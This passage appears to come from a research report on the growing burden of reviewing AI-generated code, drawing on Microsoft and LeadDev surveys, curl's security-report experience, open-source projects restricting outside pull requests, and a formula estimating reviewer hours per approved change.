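| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| Code looked right but was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
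| The same mistakes appeared across many changes | 24% | 32% |
| The author's response did not address the comments | 24% | 31% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

Except for testing, all these differences were statistically significant.

The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, or 15% to 25% of a forty-hour week. In mid-2024, Microsoft developers surveyed by Kumar and colleagues put review at about 5%, or two hours. Much of the difference may be due to sampling, since the newer survey went only to people who had recently commented on code. The newer figure is still much higher than developers want. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites the 2024 research for an ideal share of about 7%, or just under three hours.

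Surveys outside Microsoft had similar results. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 78% reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and leaders in the United States and Europe, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say…*). In the same survey, 38% said review cycles had become slower, 25% said they had become faster, and 67% said pull requests had grown.

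CodeRabbit, which sponsored the LeadDev survey, sells AI code review and benefits if customers believe that reviewers are in short supply. Fewer than half of the respondents named review as the main bottleneck. But both surveys found a growing review load, which is somewhat reassuring because Microsoft sells AI coding tools and would presumably prefer good news about them.

LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) describes an earlier survey that found less of a slowdown. Reviews took longer with AI for 29% of respondents and less time for 24%, while 47% saw no change. The two surveys used different questions, so they do not show that reviews became slower in the time between them.

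### How much weight the answers can bear

More than nine in ten of the people Newman and colleagues emailed are missing from the results. Overloaded reviewers may have ignored the email or been the most eager to answer, so the true share who find review harder than before AI could be higher or lower than 56%. The figure also doesn't measure how much harder they find it, and it relies on their memory of how review felt before AI.

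A truthful answer to the question about size can mislead, because reviewers could see oversized changes more often whether or not pull requests have grown. If the number of pull requests rises by a third and the same share of them is too large, each reviewer gets a third more oversized ones. Chen and Stratton found no significant growth in the size of pull requests in the August draft of their company study, while Houck reports that the median grew by 64% in data from DX, a company that analyses developer productivity.

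Self-reports are more useful for things that leave no record, such as a reviewer's sense of having read too little. Woodruff took the longer reviews and additional comments in Chen and Stratton's data as signs that review was holding up under load. The 47% who say they more often fall short of their own standard make that less certain. If there is more code and it has more problems, reviewers may write more comments and still leave more code unread. In the LeadDev survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, but 58% understood its intent without understanding every detail.

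However, reviewers cannot report errors they missed, so the reported rise in subtly wrong code includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed. People who distrust AI may also look harder for errors.

### Why a change can take longer to judge

A reviewer can often settle a doubt by asking the author. If a change to the calendar program adds a second routine for converting time zones, the reviewer can ask why the author did not use the existing one. Microsoft interviewees said that some authors now reply that the AI wrote it that way and they left it. The reviewer then does part of the author's job. One interviewee, for example, had tried to coach an author's agent through review comments, but the agent could not make the change properly.

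Developers make the same complaint in the forum posts collected in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026). Some felt they were the first people to look at the code they were reviewing. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. At half an hour per pull request, each reviewer would spend two and a half hours a day on review.

Without an explanation, the reviewer has to reconstruct what the change was meant to do. One Microsoft interviewee often finds unneeded additions and learns, after asking, that the author didn't mean to include them. In the survey, 56% said they now put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. Teams also seem to discuss designs less before writing code. The paper reports 44% agreement with this in its table and 56% in its text, but by either figure more respondents agreed than disagreed.

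The survey only partly supports the idea that intent gets lost. About as many respondents said they lacked the author's reasoning less often than before (33%) as said they lacked it more often (31%). Perhaps reviewers can usually recover the intent but have to work harder to do so.

AI also makes an author's track record less useful to reviewers. They used to read quickly when a colleague's code usually worked and slowly when the author was new. One interviewee now reviews every change as closely as an intern's, because a colleague's record is weak evidence about code that an agent wrote and the colleague may not have read. Suppose half of all changes used to take 15 minutes to review because the reviewer trusted the author, and the other half took an hour. If every change now takes an hour, reviewing the same number takes 60% more time.

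Telling reviewers how an author used AI could replace some of that lost information. One interviewee checks every condition in human-written code for logic errors, while another asks whether an AI-written change should exist at all. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which developers inspected and repaired code differently, and did more of some kinds of checking, when they knew a language model had written it. But other Microsoft interviewees found labels for AI-written code unhelpful or hard to apply, since much code is only partly written by AI.

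Knowing that AI wrote a change can also make reviewers demand more explanation before accepting it. Rahman and colleagues asked about a change described as tidying code without altering what it does, which had passed its automated tests. 52% said they would probably accept it without further explanation if a human wrote it, compared with 20% if AI did. The AI question always came second and its wording differed slightly, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of authorship.

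### What developers write in public

Besides studying GitHub records, Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads that mention code review. They labeled the claims in a sample of 3,100 with help from a language model, then worked out by hand how these claims fit together, producing a map of 67 causal relationships.

Many of these involve the depth of review, meaning how much attention a reviewer gives a change. A heavier load makes reviewers skim, and polished AI code makes them less wary. Distrust of AI makes them read more closely and slowly. Two teams with the same tools could therefore have opposite experiences, one with long queues and the other with quick, careless approvals. The map also contains a vicious circle, in which people who skim learn less about the code and become worse at reviewing it.

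Agarwal and colleagues present this as a theory to test. Their sources include vendors and enthusiastic early adopters, and AI may have written some of the texts. Writers also repeat one another, so the number of articles making a claim overstates how many people observed it.

The Microsoft survey supports some parts of the theory better than others. Review had become more mentally draining for 56% of respondents, while 24% disagreed. Some 53% had less patience and focus for it, and 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent. Interviewees welcomed this shift when AI tools had already cleared up small errors, but some made it because they no longer had time to read every line. According to the articles, reviewers who look only at the design stop learning how the code works. The survey was inconclusive on this, with 43% finding review less valuable for keeping up their understanding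 of the code and 38% disagreeing.

### Problems that became rarer

Interviewees complained of repeated mistakes, ignored comments and authors who did not respect their time, but survey respondents encountered all three less often than before. Newman and colleagues suggest that differences between the two groups explain this. Most of the interviewees had unusually heavy review loads, and many worked on old code, where AI tools often fail to distinguish current conventions from outdated ones. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how things go wrong, but they don't reliably show how often these problems occur.

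Pull-request descriptions improved the most, presumably because AI now writes many of them. Among respondents, 47% said descriptions lacked necessary context less often, and 20% said more often. But more reviewers met authors who could not explain their changes. A good description is now weaker evidence that the author understood the code, because AI can write it.

### Faster reviews without relief

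Of the Microsoft respondents, 82% had used AI to help them review, most often to understand a change. On speed, 68% said AI had made their reviews faster and 11% said it had made them slower. On quality, 78% saw an improvement and 4% a decline.

Yet reviewers who used AI did not find it easier to keep up. Newman and colleagues looked at whether and how often respondents had used AI for review, and whether and how often they had seen AI-generated comments on changes they reviewed. None of these four measures was associated with less difficulty, or with a smaller increase in difficulty since authors began using AI. Respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not.

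The most likely reason is that a heavy review load leads people to adopt AI. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. Suppose one developer reviews ten changes a week without AI, at half an hour each, for a total of five hours. Another reviews 30 changes a week and uses AI to cut each review from half an hour to 20 minutes, for a total of ten hours. AI saves the second developer five hours a week, but a comparison of the two would link AI with a heavier burden.

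AI can also speed up each review without reducing the total work. If it cuts the time per change by a third while the number of changes rises by half, the reviewer spends as much time reviewing as before.

The survey cannot confirm either explanation. Different respondents answered the questions about speed and about keeping up, so nobody can check whether the people who gained speed also felt some relief. Because 93% had seen comments from a review bot, there are few people without that exposure to compare them with. The time saved may also be smaller than it feels, since 28% found AI feedback hard or slow to verify at least half the time. A trial that gave the tools to randomly chosen teams first could distinguish between these possibilities.

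### Moving the checking to the author

Newman and colleagues also asked which remedies respondents had used or seen in use, and which two had helped most. These are some of the answers, leaving aside AI review tools:

| Remedy | Used or seen | In top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
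| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready before review starts | 41% | 15% |
| The team assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The system blocks very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% |
| Developers get review training or shared sessions | 12% | 10% |

Respondents chose from remedies they knew, so the ranking favours common ones. Training scored 10%, but only 12% of respondents had come across it. Most of that 12% put it in their top two, though some may have had few other remedies to choose from.

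In a separate question about AI review tools, respondents' favourite practice was again a check by the author, who would run an AI review before asking a person to review the work. In LeadDev's earlier survey, 56% of respondents already used AI to catch problems before formal review.

Such a rule can help even if it adds to the total work. In the team of ten from the section on arithmetic, a fixed group of reviewers had 100 hours a week and needed two hours per change, so the team finished 50 changes a week while its writers had 275 hours to spare. If writers spend an extra hour checking each change, and this saves the reviewer half an hour, the team finishes 67 changes a week and the writers still have plenty of time left. But the extra checking raises the total work per change from 2.5 hours to three, so if everyone on the team can review, output falls from 160 changes a week to 133.

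Some reviewers insist that authors prepare changes before review. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 67% wanted an AI-written change to pass its automated tests before they looked at it, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Vague AI-generated descriptions led 65% to postpone or skip a review, and 51% did the same with very large changes that the author had not divided clearly.

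Authors can run an AI review before submitting without learning anything about their code. An engineering manager at Microsoft asks everyone to run the team's review agent first, then asks an AI the same question afterwards to check whether they did. This exposes authors who skipped the step, but an author can still pass every finding back to the coding agent and submit the result unread. The code may be cleaner, but the reviewer still has nobody who can explain it. The manager also wants each change to come with a written plan that explains the design and the reasons for it. An agent can write that too, so the reviewer may still need to question the author.

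## Open-source maintainers facing unsolicited AI submissions

Open-source projects have little control over the strangers who send them work. By default, anyone with a GitHub account can open a pull request or file a bug report on a public project, and a maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, has to decide what to do with it. An engineering manager, by contrast, can tell authors to check their code before a colleague reads it, and can assign more people to review when the queue grows.

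People deciding whether to submit a contribution weigh their own effort against what they might gain, such as credit, experience or money, multiplied by the chance of acceptance. This comparison leaves out the maintainer's time. When a patch took a weekend to write, the effort discouraged most people who had a one-in-twenty chance of acceptance. With an agent, a patch takes a few minutes of work, so the same chance is worth taking in dozens of projects at once.

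Ashley Wolf, who directs GitHub's open-source programs, writes in the company's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* that the effort of contributing used to filter contributors. In the days of mailing lists, they had to learn a project's customs, format a patch correctly and explain why it mattered. This did not guarantee good work, but it selected people who had engaged with the project. It also kept others out. GitHub's own pull requests lowered the barrier long before AI did.

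### curl's security reports

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. From April 2019 the project paid people who reported vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit. It stopped on 31 January 2026. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the team used to confirm more than 15% of reports but had confirmed fewer than 5% since the start of 2025. He blamed AI slop (careless machine-written submissions), worse reports from people, and reporters who argued for the severity of a finding but rarely helped to fix it.

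The team had received plenty of useless reports before. Of the first 477 reports it received, over about five and a half years, it confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities and 92 as ordinary bugs, while 311 were neither. Stenberg did not consider the useless ones much of a problem at the time, because the worst took only a few minutes to dismiss. Long, well-presented reports of flaws that did not exist took far longer to dismiss, and AI made those easy to write.

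*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how much time curl's security team spends reviewing reports. In July 2025, about two reports were arriving each week, and about a fifth of that year's submissions were AI slop. Each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some colleagues might have only three hours a week for it, so a single bad report could use up all the time a volunteer has for curl that week.

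curl paid roughly $500 for a minor vulnerability. At a success rate of 5%, a report was worth $25 to its sender, a good return on a few minutes with a chatbot. A careless reporter's chances were presumably well below the average, but trying again took almost no effort. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowered people's reputation scores when curl rejected their submissions, and anyone who minded could open a new account.

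Stenberg suspects the bounty money attracted many of these reports. It can't be the whole explanation, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no meaningful increase over the same year.

As of January 2026, curl had not seen a flood of AI-generated pull requests. Stenberg thinks this is because machines can screen them. About 200 automated jobs check each change, and nobody needs to look at it until it passes. A security report, by contrast, is an argument in prose that somebody has to follow to find out whether it is true.

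### Better reports and a heavier load

Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that slop was no longer a problem. The team was again confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, and a larger share of the rest pointed to ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and were three times as likely to be confirmed, so the team had about six times as many vulnerabilities to deal with.

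| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 in total | 15.4% |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Ending the bounty may have driven away some careless reporters, but it probably explains only part of the improvement. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Most of those projects had presumably not recently cancelled a bounty, so better AI tools are the more likely cause.

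By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). In his weekly email of 18 May 2026, Stenberg mentioned 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as the project used to receive in two months.

Better submissions improved curl but gave its maintainers more work. The team can close a false report once someone has shown that it is false, but if the flaw is real, they still have to judge how serious it is, write a patch, find out when the bug first appeared, publish an advisory and discuss all this with the reporter. Stenberg, who already worked 50-hour weeks, was spending almost all his days on the reports and worried about his teammates.

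In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced the 22 vulnerabilities fixed in curl's October release. In November, he reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 81 had been confirmed so far in 2026. The bounty had produced 87 in almost seven years.

In July the team had stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, except from customers with support contracts. Stenberg writes that the maintainers felt relief within days and had time again to review pull requests for features they wanted. This is good evidence that security reports had been displacing other review. Open issues and pull requests still increased for a while because some maintainers were on holiday.

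Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities on its public issue tracker. Anyone can comment there on whether a report describes a real vulnerability and how serious it is, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*. Each report takes as much work as before, but the team hopes more people will share it. However, attackers get slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix.

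Accurate findings can still burden maintainers. On 5 November, an AI scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and found that 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one suggested a fix that would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg considers the 41 real findings fairly trivial and may reconsider taking part. But the same scanner had already found the worst flaw in the October release, the first that the team had rated high severity since 2023, so the maintainers can't safely ignore such reports, even if few of them matter to users.

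### What other projects gave as their reasons

In January 2026 tldraw, which makes a drawing tool for the web, announced that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. In *Stay away from my trash!*, its founder, Steve Ruiz (2026), attributes the decision to low-quality AI pull requests. Many looked good and passed the tests, and the team had merged a few. Then Ruiz noticed that the contributors ignored the project's template and had opened dozens of pull requests elsewhere.

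Later pull requests tried to fix bugs that did not exist. Ruiz traced them to one of his own scripts, which used an AI to expand his hasty notes into full issues. When a note was too short, the AI sometimes guessed wrong and described an imaginary bug in convincing detail. Outsiders then gave the issue to their own agents, which wrote a fix. Ruiz's rough notes had been harmless before, because nobody would spend hours on a ticket that looked so careless. Nobody checked whether the expanded issue made sense before the agents started on it. Ruiz would have done so, but the outsiders were not able to judge.

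Ruiz uses AI to write code and expects the team to do the same, but doubts that code from outsiders is still worth having. Suppose a maintainer needs six hours to write a change and one hour to review a stranger's version, so accepting that version saves five hours. If the maintainer can instead direct an agent and check its work in 45 minutes, reviewing the stranger's version takes 15 minutes longer. tldraw still invites bug reports and feature requests on its *Contributing* page.

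Godot (2026), the project behind a widely used game engine, says that reviewing contributions is tedious but rewarding when it trains a newcomer who may later become a maintainer. Volunteers find it harder to justify the time when their feedback goes to a machine. The project attributes its backlog mainly to a shortage of qualified reviewers that existed before AI, and says AI made the problem impossible to keep ignoring.

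Godot's new rules, from the end of June 2026, ban autonomous agents and substantial AI-written code. Contributors must disclose smaller uses of AI and write their own messages to maintainers. Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs permission before proposing a new feature or a major restructuring. In February, the maintainer Rémi Verschelde described second-guessing newcomers' pull requests several times a day (GamingOnLinux, 2026). Reviewers had to work out whether faulty code came from an AI or from an inexperienced person who deserved help.

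Jazzband was a cooperative for maintaining Python projects, and it let everyone who joined change the code. In March, Leidel (2026) announced in *Sunsetting Jazzband* that it would close, and named the flood of AI-generated pull requests and issues first among the reasons. Leidel is mostly concerned about access, since a group that admits every applicant can no longer assume that the worst outcome is an accidental merge. But Jazzband also had an older bottleneck, because every project transfer and infrastructure decision went through Leidel, who had warned in 2021 that this was unsustainable without serious funding. Several of its projects have moved to Django Commons, a similar group with five administrators, so part of the trouble was how Jazzband was organised.

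The Ladybird browser project stopped accepting public pull requests in June. Kling (2026), in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, cites the approaching first test release and the need for a clearer security model. Kling adds, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that a large patch used to imply a lot of effort, and that this effort was reasonable evidence of good faith. The note-taking app Joplin closes newcomers' pull requests unread. Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* attributes this to limited capacity for review and maintenance.

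| Project | What it did | Role of AI in its own account |
|---|---|---|
| curl | Ended payments for security reports | One of three causes |
| tldraw | Closes outsiders' pull requests | Main cause |
| Godot | Restricts newcomers and AI-written code | Worsened an existing shortage of reviewers |
| Jazzband | Is closing down | First reason given, alongside dependence on one person |
| Ladybird | Takes code only from maintainers | One of several reasons |
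| Joplin | Closes newcomers' pull requests | Cites review capacity instead |

### How each response changes the balance

On 13 February 2026 GitHub added two project settings, described in its *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). A project can turn off pull requests entirely, which also hides existing ones. Or it can let only collaborators, who have permission to change the code, open pull requests, while everyone else can still read and comment on them.

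Neither setting shortens a review, but turning away a small share of submissions can cut the wait considerably. In the queue example from the section on arithmetic, 13% fewer changes cut the average time by more than half. The unwanted work may also move elsewhere. In June, GitHub extended the same control to issues (*Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026).

In June, GitHub also capped how many pull requests a person without write access can have open in one project. Those that an AI agent opens count towards the cap. Submitters now have to choose what to send, because a careless pull request takes the place of a better one. But someone can still send one poor change to each of a hundred projects, and drafts don't count. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) reports that GitHub is considering limits across projects.

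Some projects screen contributors before reviewing their submissions. In Mitchell Hashimoto's Vouch system, a trusted maintainer has to vouch for contributors before they can take part. One decision then covers many submissions, which saves time if each contributor's work is consistent. As at Microsoft, though, a good record may be weaker evidence of the quality of code that an agent wrote. Newcomers also need a way to earn their first endorsement, and Godot offers one by letting them start with bug fixes and documentation.

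Disclosure rules don't reduce the number of submissions, but they help reviewers decide how to spend their time. The *AI Contributions Policy Proposal* from Blender, a 3D graphics program, notes that reviewers may gladly teach a person even when making the change themselves would be quicker, so they need to know who they are dealing with. However, contributors who want quick approval have a reason not to disclose AI use. Verschelde told users that Godot's maintainers trust disclosed AI code less and examine it more closely, according to Outlook Respawn's *Godot Draws Clear Line on AI-Assisted Contributions*.

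A submission fee would shift part of the burden of review to the sender. Stenberg rejected one for curl because international payments and refunds would create more work and the fee would also deter people with genuine findings.

Paying for more reviewers is the only one of these responses that adds capacity. Verschelde called it the only viable solution he could think of, in posts quoted in PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions*. But it is hard to get the beneficiaries to pay. During its month without security reports, curl still served companies with support contracts. This gave other commercial users an obvious reason to buy one, but Stenberg writes that none did.

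### Results so far, and what projects may lose

The evidence that the restrictions work is mostly testimony from maintainers chosen by GitHub. Nicholas Tindle of the AutoGPT project told the company that the cap had "helped us want to review pull requests again", and Mike McQuaid of Homebrew said that it kept outside contributions at a manageable level. Neither statement includes figures on review times, merges or newcomers. curl's break is better evidence because Stenberg also reported what went wrong, but it lasted only a month and covered only security reports.

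The loss of good contributions is even harder to measure, since nobody knows which pull requests were good if a project closes them unread. curl's September release gives some idea of the possible loss. It contained code from 43 authors, 29 of them new to the project. Many of the newcomers' changes may have been small, and maintainers could perhaps have made them, but curl would have had none of those 29 contributors if it had closed outside pull requests unread.

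The available figures suggest that Godot's ban on substantial AI-written code would exclude few of the changes the project merges. Over two release cycles, Godot merged about 3,700 pull requests, of which 47, or 1.3%, had AI disclosures, Outlook Respawn reports. If everyone had disclosed their AI use, the project would lose at most that share of its merged changes, but undisclosed use makes the true figure uncertain.

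Unmerged work can also be useful. A Joplin user objected to the closures because unfinished pull requests had been a good source of changes for a personal version of the program. When GitHub first let projects restrict pull requests, a critic called the feature "anti-OSS" (open-source software) and said it would shut out new members. Others replied that maintainers had always been free to refuse contributions. GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can affect good-faith first-time contributors most, and keeps the settings optional.

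Ruiz was once such a contributor. The maintainers of Excalidraw, another drawing tool, closed his pull request for new arrowheads and asked him to discuss the problem first. He did the research, worked out a design with them and then wrote a version they accepted. Closing a pull request doesn't have to drive away someone who cares about the project, as long as they have another way to contribute.

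### Older burdens and newer tools

Some of the problems maintainers now blame on AI are much older. GitHub points to the triage systems that Mozilla and GNOME built because most incoming bug reports needed filtering, and to waves of automated reports from scanning tools. Ruiz admits to once sending a text editor's maintainers a complete rewrite in another programming language because it seemed fun. Blender's proposal says review and maintenance have always been a big bottleneck. Without AI submissions, these projects would still be short of time for review, though maintainers could again recognise careless work more quickly.

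Many of the same maintainers use AI themselves. A few months before Ladybird closed to outside contributors, its developers used coding agents to produce about 25,000 lines of code in two weeks, according to Slashdot's *Ladybird Browser Stops Accepting Public Pull Requests*. At curl, AI scanners led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. AI tools also comment on curl's pull requests alongside human reviewers, and Stenberg says they regularly catch faults before the team merges the code.

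An agent could in principle sort the security reports too, but curl's maintainers most need help judging whether a bug is serious enough to count as a vulnerability, and AI tools are still poor at that. In May, a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five vulnerabilities in curl as confirmed, and the team accepted one. Across this scan and the November one, the team accepted six out of 50.

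## Reviewer hours per approved change

Reviewer hours per approved change, *H*, is the total human time spent on review, including time spent on rejected items, divided by the number of approved items. If a maintainer confirms one report in twenty, *H* includes the time spent on the other nineteen. *H* can be used to compare queues as different as curl's security reports and a company's pull requests.

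### The formula

Suppose people review *N* items and approve a share *q* of them. An approved item takes *A* hours on average, counting every reviewer and every round of comments, and a rejected item takes *R* hours. The total is *qNA* + (1 − *q*)*NR*. Dividing by the *qN* approved items gives

*H* = *A* + *R*(1 − *q*)/*q*

At an acceptance rate of *q*, reviewers reject (1 − *q*)/*q* items for each one they approve. This ratio is 19 when *q* is 5% and 0.25 when *q* is 80%. If an approval takes an hour and a rejection takes 15 minutes, the reviewer time per approved change, *H*, is 5.75 hours at 5% and 1.06 hours at 80%.

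Taking a minute off every approval saves one minute per approved change. Taking a minute off every rejection saves (1 − *q*)/*q* minutes, which is more whenever reviewers reject over half of what they see. Rejections are often short already, though, so there may be less to cut. Halving *R* saves more than halving *A* only if *q* is below *R*/(*A* + *R*), which is 20% in this example:

| Acceptance rate | *H*, in hours | If approvals take half as long | If rejections take half as long |
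|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.75 | 5.25 | 3.38 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 80% | 1.06 | 0.56 | 1.03 |

Reviewers can reject faster if they can tell early that a change isn't worth reading. Entry conditions like those in the survey by Rahman and colleagues help, but they can also turn away good work. Suppose five of 100 security reports are genuine and a quick check cuts the time for each rejection from 15 minutes to five. *H* falls from 5.75 hours to 2.6. If the check also discards one of the five genuine reports, *H* is still only 3 hours, little more than half the original figure, even though the team has missed a real vulnerability.

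A falling acceptance rate raises *H* even if reviews take no longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 open-source projects in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. If the expected rate were 50%, for example, the actual rate would be 41%, and rejections per approval would rise from 1 to 1.44.

The acceptance rate should cover only items that somebody reviewed. Dao and colleagues found that 28.3% of agent pull requests merged in under a minute and that projects accepted 68.7% of the rest, or 0.46 rejections per approval. Including the instant merges raises the acceptance rate to about 78% and lowers the ratio to 0.29, which understates the rejections per reviewed approval by more than a third. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of agent changes, and nobody knows how much time people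 spent on those.

*H* can also rise because a project starts reviewing properly. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of projects that merged all their agent pull requests without recorded review fell from 34% to 13% between May 2025 and February 2026. For projects that made this change, the rise from almost no recorded reviewer time to some is presumably an improvement.

### How long one review takes

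Researchers have often published how many comments reviews receive and how many days they take, but rarely how many minutes reviewers spend on them. At Google, from 2014 to 2016, developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on review and reviewed a median of four changes a week, which gives about 48 minutes per change. This estimate is only a starting point because it divides an average by a median and the code was written by people.

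*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that formal inspections of the kind Fagan described took weeks and sometimes months. It also cites experiments in which a more formal process lengthened reviews without increasing the number of defects found, and in which the reviewers' expertise mattered most.

The same paper describes a randomized trial at Meta in late 2024 that measured how long reviewers had each change open on screen. When a reviewer left a comment, an AI wrote a patch to address it. Showing these patches to reviewers raised their viewing time by 6.7%, according to the results table. (The text gives 5.5%, which the table lists as the increase in the total time changes spent in review.) Engineers said they felt obliged to check the AI's patch as well as the author's code. Meta then hid the patches from reviewers unless they chose to open them, and a second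 trial found no significant slowdown. Authors kept accepting the patches at about the same rate. The trial measured the right quantity, but the paper reports only percentages, so it doesn't provide a value for *A*.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether believing that an AI wrote code makes reviewers spend longer on it. They tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners reviewing four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a passage with the label, and others saw the same passage without it.

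Participants looked longer at labelled code. The label added 15 seconds (60%) on a 25-line passage, and five seconds to a viewing time of about 15 seconds on a six-line passage. It made little difference on very short or simple passages. The length of participants' eye movements, which the researchers use as a sign of thoroughness, did not change.

The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt. The files were self-contained and came without tests. Ten minutes for 77 lines is about 460 lines an hour, but the time limit set that pace, so it is weak evidence of how fast people can review code in a system they have to understand.

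The number of comments on a change may be a poor measure of the time reviewers spend on it. LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026) reports on a year-long study of 3.52 million changes in which AI-generated ones received 1.39 times as many comments and 1.92 times as many discussions that blocked approval. In Chen and Stratton's revised data on firms, comments per pull request also rose by 39%, but review labour per pull request rose by only about 6%. If both figures are right, most of the extra comments took little human time, perhaps because machines wrote some of them.

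In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by how much time each takes. For AI-written changes, writing feedback dropped 0.81 places, to an average rank of 6.06, and reasoning about difficult logic stayed near the top. Reviewers seem to divide their time differently, but a ranking can't show whether they spend more time in total.

Elumalai (2025), in *Why Senior Developers Are Actually Less Productive with AI Copilot*, reports that senior developers spend 4.3 minutes on each AI suggestion and juniors spend 1.2. The article attributes these figures to an unnamed study of 250 developers at five organisations, so readers can't check how the time was measured. The estimates below don't use these figures.

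### What METR recorded

The best minute-by-minute record of people checking AI output comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It covers developers checking code for their own changes, before a colleague sees it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025.

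The researchers labelled screen recordings at intervals of about ten seconds. In 44 recordings of tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. The study's tasks averaged two hours, so 9% is about 11 minutes per task. Three-quarters of the developers reported reading every line of AI-generated code, and 56% often had to make major changes.

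Rejected output added to the work, as the formula predicts. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they rejected at least 1.3 for each one they accepted. One developer spent an hour or more trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the result and starting again by hand, so *R* can be larger than *A*.

The trial did not record how long colleagues took to review the finished pull requests. After that review, authors went on working for 15 minutes when AI was allowed and nine minutes when it was not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

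The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, which is a reason to distrust estimates of time saved or lost, including those in surveys of reviewers. The hours spent on a single task seem to be easier to log accurately. On tasks with recordings, the developers' reported times implied a 24% slowdown, and the recordings implied a 25% slowdown.

METR (2026) explained in February why it could not simply repeat the experiment with newer tools. It had started a second round in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. More developers declined to take part than before because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

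In the raw results, returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures weak evidence and thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the study. The 19% slowdown therefore describes early 2025 rather than current tools.

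Time had also become harder to record because some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent was running and could not easily say how long each task had taken. The same problem will arise in timing reviews when one person supervises several agents and checks their output in turn.

### An estimate for a company team

For a company where one colleague reviews each change, the available figures give a range of about half an hour to an hour and a half:

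| Input | Low | Middle | High | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per approval, *A* | 30 min | 48 min | 67 min | Middle derived from Google's measurements; low assumed; high assumes time rises with comments, by 39% |
| Time per rejection, *R* | 15 min | 30 min | 67 min | Assumed |
| Acceptance rate, *q* | 90% | 80% | 69% | 69% measured for public agent changes; others assumed |
| Result, *H* | 32 min | 56 min | 97 min | Calculated |

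Someone who reviews for eight hours a week could approve about 15 changes a week in the low case, nine in the middle case and five in the high case. Eight hours is the midpoint of the range that the median respondent gave in the recent Microsoft survey. If company rules require two reviewers and both read everything, *H* doubles.

The high case probably has too much time per approval, because review labour per pull request rose little in Chen and Stratton's data. But none of the cases includes the author's own checking. Adding the 11 minutes from METR's recordings would bring the middle case to 67 minutes. If an agent wrote the whole change, the author may need much longer than 11 minutes to check it, or may not check it at all.

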